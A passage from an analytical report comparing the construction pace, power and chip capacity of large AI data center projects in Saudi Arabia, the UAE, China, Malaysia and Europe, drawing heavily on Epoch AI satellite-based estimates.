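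Apart from the national plan, about 450 MW of Humain's capacity, or about 7% of the 6 GW, was under construction, under contract or out to tender, assuming the projects don't overlap. None of these announcements lists any capacity in service. Humain may well be running smaller installations, but it has not yet announced a working AI site on the scale of the two buildings in Abu Dhabi.

The chip orders are small too. Humain's October plan for up to 84 MW of Nvidia chips equals about 7% of the IT power at Colossus 2. An unnamed American customer will use 50 of the 84 MW, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The plan's newer Vera Rubin systems will follow in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026).

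Humain seems to be securing power before chips. In November, Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend it up to $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) divides this into $373 million for substations and power lines that could serve up to 1 GW, and $293 million for about 25 MW of chips. At Epoch's estimate of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and network, 25 MW would cost $650 million, so the $293 million would cover less than half of that.

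The deal may simply reflect that a large substation takes two to three years to build and keeps its value for decades, whereas chips bought before the data halls are ready lose value in storage. Nexithon Technologies goes further and reads the deal as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips. If Humain places its orders immediately, a gigawatt connection could be live between late 2028 and late 2029.

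### Which step has set the date

Construction has determined the timeline for the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi. The US government approved the first 35,000 chips in November 2025. The first batch of advanced chips had reached the UAE by about June 2026, according to an embassy statement quoted in Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. The halls were finished about six months after the chips arrived.

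Chip supply might have become the limiting factor if Khazna had built faster. If the halls had been ready in spring 2026, G42 could have filled only about a third of them under its November licence. The US government eased the rules in July, but the number of chips delivered since then is not public.

The late start on the other eight buildings matters much more for reaching frontier scale than the delay of a few months to the first two. It has already pushed back Epoch's projected date for the full gigawatt by about a year. Neither G42 nor Khazna has given a reason. The war may have contributed, but Epoch had seen no sign of further construction in November 2025, three months before the war began. G42 also had no assurance until July 2026 that it could import enough chips for a gigawatt, so it had good reason not to build halls for them.

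Saudi Arabia's projects have been held up before construction by the need to choose builders, sign customers and arrange finance. The 100 MW at Oxagon will be the first good evidence of how fast Humain can build.

The construction record in Abu Dhabi suggests that if Khazna had started all ten buildings in June 2025 and kept up the pace of the first two, the whole gigawatt would be entering commissioning now. That schedule would have required several times the workforce and equipment, and hundreds of thousands of chips that G42 didn't yet have permission to import.

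## Projects in China, and the large sites in Malaysia

Companies in China can build halls and get power, but mostly can't get enough good chips. In Abu Dhabi, by contrast, G42 can now import Nvidia's best chips but has built only a fifth of the halls for them. Three large Chinese sites with dated records opened their first buildings in 15 to 20 months, about as quickly as Stargate Abilene in Texas, but then grew far more slowly. The biggest of the three holds about 123,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), less than a tenth of Colossus 2. One campus in Johor, Malaysia, where most companies could buy Nvidia chips without a licence until November 2026, has almost five times the capacity of that Chinese site.

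### Does China build faster?

Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said in late 2025 that an American AI data center took about three years to go from ground-breaking to operation, while the Chinese could build a hospital in a weekend. Huang had a commercial reason to stress China's strength, because Nvidia was asking the US government to let it sell more chips in China.

Satellite records now allow a comparison of three campuses in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a campus near Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, owned by Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* covers the internet company Alibaba's site in Hebei province. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers another campus in Inner Mongolia, which the data center company VNET may have built for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

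| Site | Work began | Months to first operation | Latest stage | MW per month | H100e per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | October 2023 | 20 | 170 MW after 34 months | 5 | 2,400 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | May 2024 | 16–17 | 169 MW after 20 months | 8 | 1,600 |
| VNET Ulanqab | March 2024 | 15 | 221 MW after 20 months | 11 | 6,100 |
| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | 16 | 824 MW after 29 months | 28 | 35,000 |
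| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 8 | 1,246 MW after 21 months | 59 | 70,000 |

These records don't support Huang's claim. The Chinese sites took about as long as Abilene to open a first building, and at least twice as long as Colossus 2, which started with an existing warehouse. The fastest American projects also take less than the three years Huang gave. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

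Horinger fell behind Abilene after the first building, with Abilene adding power more than five times as fast and computing capacity about fifteen times as fast. VNET's average of 11 MW a month overstates the site's pace because it covers only the period up to December 2025, when the fourth building opened. Epoch has recorded no new capacity there since, so the average to the end of November 2026 is about 7 MW a month.

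Chinese crews can work quickly. VNET's campus grew from 38 to 221 MW between July and December 2025, or about 37 MW a month, which is faster than Abilene's average. Its first buildings took roughly a year each from land clearing to operation. But the next four, on land VNET cleared in late 2024, were still unfinished in mid-2026 and will probably take two years each. Since the company and campus are the same, the slower pace probably reflects something other than VNET's building methods.

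The power estimates are firmer than the computing estimates. Epoch AI's estimate of Zhangbei's power hardly depends on which chips the site uses, but Epoch cut its estimate of the site's computing capacity from 130,000 H100e in June 2026 to 32,000 by mid-July. It now assumes that Alibaba uses Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to satisfy earlier US export rules. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak speed, so 32,000 H100e would be about 210,000 H20s.

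The dates are also partly inferred. Epoch had only two detailed images of Zhangbei. In the second, from December 2025, snow lay in the fan openings of some new chillers. Running chillers blow out warm air, which would have melted the snow, so Epoch concluded that those units were still off.

### Epoch AI's study of Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives the most careful public estimate of a Chinese site. Cottier and Bye bought detailed satellite images of the campus, which has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. They excluded the northern zone because it has few cooling towers and is therefore unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Epoch's cooling model gave 286 MW of IT power capacity for four buildings in the other two zones.

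Judging from satellite images, three of the four buildings seemed to be in use by August 2026. One image showed water vapour over a cooling tower. Another showed coloured ghosting around fan blades, which meant the fans were turning, because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment.

Epoch multiplies the halls' capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone, rather than assuming that the halls are full. This lowers the figure for the four buildings from 286 MW to about 217 MW, and the figure for the three running ones to 170 MW.

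Cottier and Bye used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips were inside, assuming four months between sale and installation. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's best chip of 2025, and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e, so the 910Cs alone provide about 80,000. The total estimate is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Cottier and Bye put Horinger at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, in Memphis, which implies roughly 1.1 million H100e at Colossus 2. By the end of November, Epoch's estimate for Colossus 2 had risen to 1,475,000 H100e while Horinger had not changed, which lowers Horinger's share to 5.5%. Horinger's fourth building should open around 22 December and bring it to 104,000 H100e, or 7% again if Colossus 2 does not grow. Even the top of the 90% interval would be less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity.

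Horinger may not be the largest site in China. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it: VNET's campus and Huawei's site in Wuhu, near Shanghai. Chang and Li report in *China turns farmland into AI powerhouse to rival Stargate* that Huawei runs the Wuhu hub jointly with the three state telecom companies.

### Why the sites grow slowly

At Horinger, finished or nearly finished buildings have waited a long time for equipment. In February 2025 Building 4 lacked only several cooling towers, but it opened about 15 months later, in May 2026. Comparable gaps at large American sites have mostly been six to eight months. Huawei has also been slow to start new buildings. By August 2026, almost three years after crews cleared the land, it had begun only one more, which Epoch expects to open in February 2028.

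The empty racks also suggest that buildings are not the main constraint, because a builder short of halls would fill the ones it had. The racks could be empty either because Huawei lacked chips or because customers didn't want them.

Weak demand may explain part of the delay in 2024 and early 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved new sites even as demand for AI computing slowed. The plans were also small by frontier standards. Even with every planned chip, all 39 sites together would have had less than 8% of Colossus 2's present capacity.

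By the second half of 2026, chips had become the limit on projects in China. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has delayed selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand in China. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, can't buy the computing power it needs.

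Huawei could have made Horinger larger by giving it more of its own chips, since the campus had used about 11% of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026. But even all 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs that Huawei had sold by then, roughly 920,000 H100e in total, would not have been enough for a frontier-scale cluster.

### What limits Huawei's chip output

Huawei designs its Ascend chips, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, produces most of the processors. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, counts 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million in 2026. The type of memory available largely determines which chips Huawei can make.

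| Chip | Expected output in 2026 | Memory | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | Chinese HBM for 240,000, smuggled HBM for the rest | 160,000 |

Epoch puts Huawei's annual AI chip production at 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. That would not be enough for one frontier-scale cluster. The H200-class chips that the United States has approved for China would add about the same amount of computing power if they arrived.

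Memory is the tightest limit. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before US export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects that stock to run out this year. Huawei will then depend mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, which is only beginning to mass-produce HBM. Epoch estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make about a million H100e a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

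That forecast may be too low, since it leaves out chips such as the 950PR that don't need HBM and provide more than two-fifths of this year's computing capacity. The 950PR moves data at 1.6 terabytes a second, less than half the speed of the 950DT. It suits reading the prompt, the first stage of answering a user, but is a poor substitute in work that needs fast memory. Smuggled HBM could also raise output. In one of Epoch's scenarios, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply to it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, and still makes only 11% as much computing capacity as Nvidia.

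Manufacturing yield, the share of chips that work, is another problem. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite yields below 50% at SMIC and about 90% at TSMC for similar processes. Larger dies, the pieces of silicon that make up a chip, are more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, the expected yield is

yield = e^(−*D* × *A*)

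where *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the die's area. The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² and the 950 has two of about 400 mm². Suppose half of the larger dies work. At the same defect rate, 66% of the smaller ones would work, and about 1.7 times as many would fit on a wafer, giving 2.2 times as many good dies. Each 950 has only about two-thirds of a 910C's computing speed, but a wafer of 950s would still provide almost one and a half times as much computing capacity.

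Smaller dies make the chip weaker. An Ascend 950 has about half the peak speed of an H100, which Nvidia began selling in 2022, and a fifth of the speed of the chips now going into Colossus 2. These comparisons understate the 950's value for some work, because it doubles its speed in 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 does not support, and the 950DT's memory is about as fast as the H100's.

Chip efficiency also determines how large the power supply must be. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, the 910C performs about 1,140 billion 16-bit operations per joule, compared with 1,410 billion for the H100 and 2,250 billion for Nvidia's B200. The site estimates show a similar difference, with 476 H100e per megawatt at Horinger and 557 at VNET's campus, compared with almost 1,200 at Colossus 2.

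Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two chip generations. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to the B200, which Nvidia launched in 2024. Most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or more dies per chip, because SMIC cannot buy the machines to print much finer circuits. Somala and Bye (2026) report in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei presented a faster schedule in September, but they still expect the company to trail Nvidia through 2030.

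Huawei tries to compensate by linking more chips into one fast network. Its current system joins 384, and one due at the end of 2026 will join 8,192, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. The 8,192 and 72 figures aren't directly comparable, because every chip in Nvidia's rack can reach every other at full speed, while data crossing Huawei's largest system has to pass through several layers of switches that may be congested.

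Software could also delay useful work after the chips are in place. Epoch reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascends, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. Shan and Patel, however, consider Huawei's software already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, perhaps by 2027. Their evidence includes the Ascend versions of several software tools that DeepSeek released in September 2026. Those tools make the chips easier to use, but they don't prove that a training run on hundreds of thousands of Ascends would work.

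### A million H100e in Chinese chips

The number of chips in a frontier-scale cluster is one million divided by the H100e of each chip, so a cluster of 910Cs would need 1,000,000 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 1.32 million chips. The power figures below assume the same computing capacity per megawatt as at existing sites. For the 950, they rely on Epoch's projection that the next building at Horinger would add about 37,000 H100e and 135 MW.

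| Chip | Chips needed | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 1.32 million | 1.8–2.1 GW |
| Ascend 950 | 2 million | About 3.6 GW |
| Nvidia GB200 or GB300 | 400,000 | 0.8–0.9 GW |

The 950's power figure is the least certain, because it is based on one unfinished building that may have more cooling than its chips need. China's grid could power a site of either size, but getting enough chips would be difficult. Huawei will make only about 1.1 million 950s of both types in 2026, and it can't make many more 910Cs without foreign memory.

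The time a Chinese buyer would need to collect the chips depends on its share of Huawei's output. If output stayed at 880,000 H100e a year, a buyer with an 11% share would need about ten years. A 25% share would reduce that to four and a half years, and a 50% share to about two years and three months. Only the government could secure half of the output for one site, and doing so would leave dozens of other companies short of chips.

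Imported chips would change this calculation more than faster building would. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that opposes looser export controls, estimates that three million H200s would exceed what China could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029.

### Gigawatt plans in Ulanqab and nationwide

Ulanqab, about 350 km north-west of Beijing, has cold weather and cheap power, and more than a dozen companies plan data centers there. DeepSeek's project first became public in April 2026, when the company advertised jobs managing a data center there from initial planning to operation, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026).

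The one-gigawatt figure comes from a Bloomberg report of 30 July, which ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026) links to. According to a Chinese account of the same report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), DeepSeek would build some of the capacity itself and rent the rest from other companies. Two of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said it wanted at least part of the site running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. That would be at least about 20 months after the job advertisements, so even the planned schedule is no faster than what Abilene achieved.

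In September, Bloomberg added that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, with the timing depending on Huawei's production (TechNode (2026)). At half an H100e each, they would provide about 80,000 H100e, roughly what Horinger has now. DeepSeek intends to use them to answer users' queries and has no current plans to train models on them. It has not confirmed the order, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

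A gigawatt of these chips provides much less computing capacity. At the efficiency Epoch projects for the 950, a gigawatt site would hold about 270,000 H100e, or around 500,000 with 910Cs. DeepSeek could finish the whole site on time and still be well short of today's frontier, unless it waited for later chips or obtained foreign ones. The same applies to Zhipu, another Chinese developer, which plans a gigawatt site with only Chinese chips.

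VNET's campus is further along. Epoch projects that it will reach 700 MW and 388,000 H100e by September 2027, 41 months after work began. The power figure is plausible, but Epoch bases the computing figure on the use of 910Cs throughout. VNET's tenant would need about 350,000 more of them, roughly four-fifths of Huawei's expected 2026 output. If the tenant had to use 950s in the new buildings, the total would be closer to 250,000 H100e.

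On 6 August 2026 the energy company Envision opened what it calls the world's largest single AI computing facility, also in Ulanqab. China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) gives its floor area as 120,000 square metres, slightly more than the warehouse at Colossus 2. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports a planned capacity of 2 GW. Neither figure shows how many chips are working. Both newspapers belong to the state or the Communist Party and repeat the company's description.

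*China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a still larger national plan, a five-year draft for a network of data centers with 80% Chinese technology. This, too, comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Bloomberg, according to Nieuws.nl's *China bouwt landelijk netwerk van AI-datacenters* (2026). The Dutch article gives the original sum, about 2 trillion yuan, and reports that several government bodies were working on the plan with state companies.

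At Epoch's standard cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt, $295 billion would pay for almost 8 GW. If every site were as efficient as Horinger, that would provide about 3.7 million H100e, the same as Epoch projects for a single American campus, Meta's Hyperion, at the start of 2028. This comparison somewhat understates what China could build, because construction probably costs less there and later Ascends will be faster. But the plan would spread the money across the country, and Huawei's production capacity would limit how many chips it could buy.

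### How the Johor campus grew

Johor is the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Fortune (2025) attributes Johor's data center boom partly to scarcity in Singapore, which imports both water and power. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and has since allowed only limited growth, so developers moved to Johor.

The largest AI site in Malaysia is DayOne Nusajaya. Its owner, Singapore-based DayOne, split from the Chinese data center operator GDS in 2025, according to Data Center Map's *DayOne Gerbang Nusajaya*. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the campus would reach 490,000 H100e by October. It has since raised that projection to 584,000, according to its *DayOne Nusajaya*.

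| Date | Months from land clearing | Buildings in use | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024, or earlier | 19 | 2 | 50 MW | 34,000 |
| January 2026 | 32 | 6 | 240 MW | 282,000 |
| October 2026 | 40 | 10 | 473 MW | 584,000 |

The last row is partly a forecast. The newest detailed image dates from March 2026, and in early April Epoch still recorded construction at the edges of the last four halls. Epoch allowed three months to finish them and three more to bring them to full capacity.

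Computing capacity grew 17-fold in 21 months while power grew only ninefold, because the later buildings hold Nvidia's B300 chips instead of H100s. If the campus used Ascend chips at Horinger's efficiency, the same 473 MW would provide only about 225,000 H100e. Chip access explains much of Johor's advantage over China. Counted from land clearing, the campus added about 12 MW a month, which is close to VNET's pace up to December 2025 and not exceptional. It added 20 MW a month after the first two buildings opened.

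Several things made the later growth easier. DayOne already had a first phase on the campus, three buildings with 69.5 MW, which Data Center Map's *DayOne Nusajaya Tech Park Campus* describes as GDS's first site in South-East Asia. Epoch excludes these buildings from its totals, so the 19 months to first operation are for an expansion by a company that already knew the site. DayOne's *Johor, Malaysia Data Center* advertises land with power ready for customers, and the national utility's fast-track scheme for data centers may have shortened the wait for connections. DayOne also uses prefabricated building parts, according to the investment research company Sacra. *DayOne Invests Approx. RM28 Billion To Expand Malaysian Data Centre In Johor* (Ganesan, 2026) reports a further investment of about 28 billion ringgit, or roughly $7 billion.

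No public record shows who uses the computers. DayOne is a landlord that rents whole halls to large customers, and Epoch lists the owner of the chips as unknown and names no user. Press reports have described ByteDance as a large customer of data centers in Johor, but that doesn't show who occupies these ten buildings. The owner is probably not Chinese, because a Chinese company would have needed a US licence to import the B300s, unless the chips arrived illegally. The owner could still have legally rented them to a Chinese company.

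The share of a campus used by Chinese customers matters more under the new US rule, because the operator now needs a licence if that share exceeds about 0.13%. A campus with mostly Chinese users could lose its main customers even with its buildings, power and chips in place.

Nusajaya would need about 416,000 more H100e to reach a million. With B300s, that would take another 320 MW, or about 16 months at the campus's pace since the end of 2024. But Epoch projects no growth beyond 473 MW on this campus. DayOne has bought another 65 acres nearby, which are still undeveloped. New projects also face a national moratorium on data centers. TechNode Global describes a smaller developer's campus in Nusajaya as one of the few with both site approval and a power allocation despite the moratorium. A non-American owner would also now need a US license for the extra chips.

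## Projects in Europe

Most European companies can import Nvidia's best chips without a US licence, so they don't face the chip shortage that holds back China. Yet Europe is further from a frontier-scale cluster than Abu Dhabi or Johor. Its best-documented AI site, in Sines, Portugal, had about 32,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) in April 2026, or 2% of what Colossus 2 has now. Private developers in Europe can fill a finished building with chips in under six months, but some have waited a year or more for a tenant, a grid connection or planning consent. The EU's "AI gigafactories" programme probably can't start construction until at least 26 months after its announcement.

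### Sines

Start Campus, a data center developer, plans six buildings on industrial land next to a closed coal power station at Sines, on Portugal's Atlantic coast. Start Campus reuses the power station's seawater intake for cooling instead of building a new one, according to Construction Digital's *Start Campus*. The dates below come mainly from Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* (2026), and the power supply date comes from DCD's *Start Campus launches SIN01 facility in Sines, Portugal*.

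| Date | Months from land clearing | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | −10 | Government classes the project as one of national interest |
| January 2022 | 0 | Land clearing begins |
| August 2024 | 31 | Start Campus secures power for the full 1.2 GW |
| October 2024 | 34 | First building finished |
| October 2025 | 45 | Deal to install AI chips for Microsoft announced |
| Early April 2026 | 51 | 12,600 GB300s in place; clearing visible for the second building |
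| September 2027 | 69 | Second building due |

The first building took more than twice as long as Abilene's, then went a year without a large AI customer. In October 2025, Start Campus (2025) announced that Nscale, a British company that rents out AI chips, would install GB300s there for Microsoft. The chips were in place within six months. Power, chips and permits were all available by then, so the lack of a committed tenant probably delayed the building's use for AI.

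Work on the second building also started late. In March 2025, ECO News' *Start Campus to start construction of second data centre building in Sines* reported that work was planned to start by the end of June. Epoch's only detailed image, from April 2026, shows faint outlines of roads and foundations, so the start slipped by up to nine months.

Epoch projects that the second building at Sines will add 200 MW and bring the site to 472,000 H100e in September 2027, a date taken from the developer's factsheet. That allows 18 months from land clearing. If Sines needs the 21 to 24 months that seem likely for the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, the building will open between January and April 2028. The chip schedule also makes September look early. *Start Campus in Sines to add 66,000 AI chips for Microsoft* (Laxmidas, 2026) reports that Nscale will install its 66,000 Nvidia Rubin chips only "from late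 2027".

At about 8.8 H100e each, those 66,000 chips would provide 580,000 H100e, but Epoch projects only 440,000 for the building, or about 50,000 chips. Nscale may intend the remaining chips for a later building.

Sines would need a third building to reach a million H100e. For the campus to reach 1.2 GW, the last four buildings must average about 240 MW. At the second building's 2,200 H100e per megawatt, each would add about 530,000 H100e. Start Campus aims to complete the site by 2030. If it spaces the remaining buildings evenly, the third could open no earlier than the second half of 2028, at least six and a half years after land clearing. Epoch AI has seen outlines of other buildings on neighbouring land, so some work on the remaining buildings may have begun.

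### Narvik, Loughton and Fouju

Three other sites have shorter records, and two of them have already missed their dates.

| | Narvik, Norway | Loughton, England | Fouju, France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned power | 230 MW, then 520 MW | 90 MW grid supply | 1.4 GW |
| Announced | July 2025 | 2025 | May 2025 |
| Planning consent | – | 2026 | – |
| Start of work | 2025 | Planned for spring 2026 | Planned for late 2026 |
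| First operation, as promised | End of 2026 | Spring 2027, already a revised date | 2028 |
| Latest position | Buildings due in 2027 | No power in time; tenant gone | No change announced |

Narvik, inside the Arctic Circle, has cheap hydropower and a cool climate. OpenAI, Nscale and the Norwegian investment group Aker originally planned to build a data centre there, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to build its first European data centre in Norway, with partners* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* set a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, 17 months after the announcement. Construction began in 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale, Nordkraft Form Venture to Run Narvik AI Data Center* (2026).

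OpenAI never completed a deal for the capacity at Stargate Norway in Narvik. In April 2026 Microsoft, which already had a $6.2 billion commitment at the site, agreed to rent another 30,000 chips there, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). By September the contractor Hent had contracts for three buildings totaling 100 MW, which it expects to finish in 2027 (Fenstad, *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, 2026). Those buildings would provide less than half of the site's first 230 MW.

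Microsoft's new order would provide about as much computing capacity as the original plan with far fewer chips, although ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* calls it "a far cry" from that plan. The 30,000 additional Rubin-generation chips would provide about 264,000 H100e. The 230 MW first planned would have suited 100,000 GB300s, which provide about 253,000. The change has therefore delayed the site more than it has reduced its computing capacity.

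The change of tenant probably doesn't explain all of the delay, because Microsoft made its first commitment only two months after the launch. Construction may have delayed the project more. Nscale's smaller site at Glomfjord, further south, was six months behind schedule in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026). ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода* (2026) attributes that delay to slow building work, restrictions by local authorities, a transformer fire and leaks in the cooling system. Nscale has also applied to the grid operator for a gigawatt at a third Norwegian site, in Helgeland, but Fenstad reports that the application is still in the queue.

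Nscale changed the schedule for its proposed data centre in Loughton, north-east of London, so that it could install Rubin chips, and then expected to start building in the second quarter of 2026 and open a year later, according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale latest to face public backlash over proposed data centre*. Residents, the local council and planning officers objected. BTW Media reports that the investment minister wrote to the council in support of the project.

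Nscale got planning permission, but then learned that its 90 MW grid connection would not be ready for the planned opening. The Next Web's *Britain's flagship AI data centre can't get the power to switch on* describes a search for on-site power, and The Energy Mag's *Nscale's £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay* mentions talks with the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy. In October 2026, Microsoft withdrew as the main tenant after several delays (Røise, 2026, *Microsoft trekker seg ut av stor Nscale-avtale*). Nscale now has to find both power and a customer for the site, which would have less than a tenth of the power that a frontier-scale cluster needs.

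Of the three projects, only the one at Fouju, south-east of Paris, is planned at frontier scale. The French state investment bank Bpifrance, Abu Dhabi's MGX, the French AI company Mistral and Nvidia announced it in May 2025. They planned to start building in the second half of 2026 and to open the first part in 2028, so even without delays it would start operating about three years after the announcement. Mistral already runs a much smaller campus in the Paris region. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) describes that campus as one of the largest AI data centers in the EU.

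### The EU's AI gigafactories

On 11 February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, large sites where European companies and researchers could train advanced models. xAI began clearing land for its Colossus 2 cluster later that month. Colossus 2 had more than a gigawatt of IT power by the time the first round of bidding for gigafactories closed.

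| Date | Months from announcement | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2025 | 0 | Announcement |
| 9 December 2025 | 10 | EU governments approve the legal basis |
| January 2026 | 11 | Regulation 2026/150 adopted |
| 30 July 2026 | 18 | Call for bids opens |
| 12 November 2026 | 21 | Original deadline |
| 3 December 2026 | 22 | Deadline for the three larger sites |
| 4 February 2027 | 24 | Deadline for the four smaller sites |
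| Spring to summer 2027 | 26–29 | Likely contracts and earliest construction |
| Autumn 2028 to early 2029 | 44–47 | First operation, if each site takes the full 18 months allowed |

Agence Europe's *EU Council gives go-ahead for first artificial intelligence ‘gigafactories’* reports the December approval. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU body that buys Europe's shared supercomputers, runs the tender. Its *FAQs AI Gigafactories* gave February 2026 as the earliest date for the call, which opened five months after that. Selection was scheduled for early 2027 in EuroHPC's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), published before the two extensions. The contract dates in the table assume that evaluation takes as long as first planned.

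Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the Commission's target for the sites to be operating. A builder that used the full 18 months would have needed a contract around the end of 2026 to meet that target.

In October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had extended the deadline for AI gigafactory bids after receiving none. The lack of bids is weak evidence of low demand, because the deadline was then still three weeks away and companies often submit large tenders in the last few days. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) attributes the next extension to some member states needing more time to approve their budgets and commit money.

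The EU's AI Gigafactories program has two phases. The rules set each site's size as a multiple of the chips in Europe's most powerful AI factory, one of the EU's existing public AI computing centers. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives final sizes of 75,000 and 100,000 chips, which implies a base of 25,000 chips. The funding amounts come from CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.

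| | Each of four smaller sites | Each of three larger sites |
|---|---|---|
| EU money, phase one | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money, phase two | Up to €400 million more | Up to €800 million more |
| Chips, phase one | At least 25,000 | Up to 50,000 |
| Chips, phase two | At least 75,000 | At least 100,000 |

The EU's share is €5 billion, which member states have to match. The Commission hopes private investors will contribute €20 billion, for a total of €30 billion. But only €1 billion of the EU's share, for phase one, is firm. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the other €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

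The public money also arrives late in the project, because under the tender the EU promises to buy computing time rather than help pay for the computers. The regulation allowed either. The EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, so a bidder must first raise the money to build and find other customers for most of the capacity. Those customers may include American cloud companies, although one purpose of the programme is to reduce Europe's dependence on them.

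The budget for all seven sites is €30 billion (about $34 billion). At Epoch's standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 0.9 GW, less than one frontier-scale cluster. The Commission estimated that each site would cost at least €4–5 billion, but at the projected cost of the second building at Sines, 100,000 Rubin chips and their halls would cost about €13 billion ($15 billion). Bidders could meet the chip numbers more cheaply with older models, but 100,000 GB300s would give a site only 250,000 H100e. The same number of Rubins would give it about 880,000, close to frontier scale by today's measure.

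Consortia may also spread one gigafactory over several sites. Nokia, Nscale, the telecom company Telia and two partners plan a bid with sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). Each site can then use a smaller grid connection, but the split has the same drawback for large training runs as the UAE's plan to disperse its campus.

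Some potential bidders for the EU's AI gigafactory programme have lost patience. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, became less interested because the tender was long and complex, according to a source cited in The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart*. It is building a data center south of Berlin without waiting for EU money. A manager at České Radiokomunikace, the leading Czech bidder, called the latest postponement unprofessional (Sedlák, in *Sliby vs. realita*). The company is already building near Prague and would expand the site if its bid succeeded.

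### JUPITER, a finished public project

The JUPITER supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, shows how long EuroHPC took to deliver a large machine once it had money and a site. JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly equal to one H100 in peak speed, so its capacity is about 24,000 H100 equivalents, or 1.6% of Colossus 2's.

| Date | Months from site selection | Step |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 0 | EuroHPC chooses Jülich |
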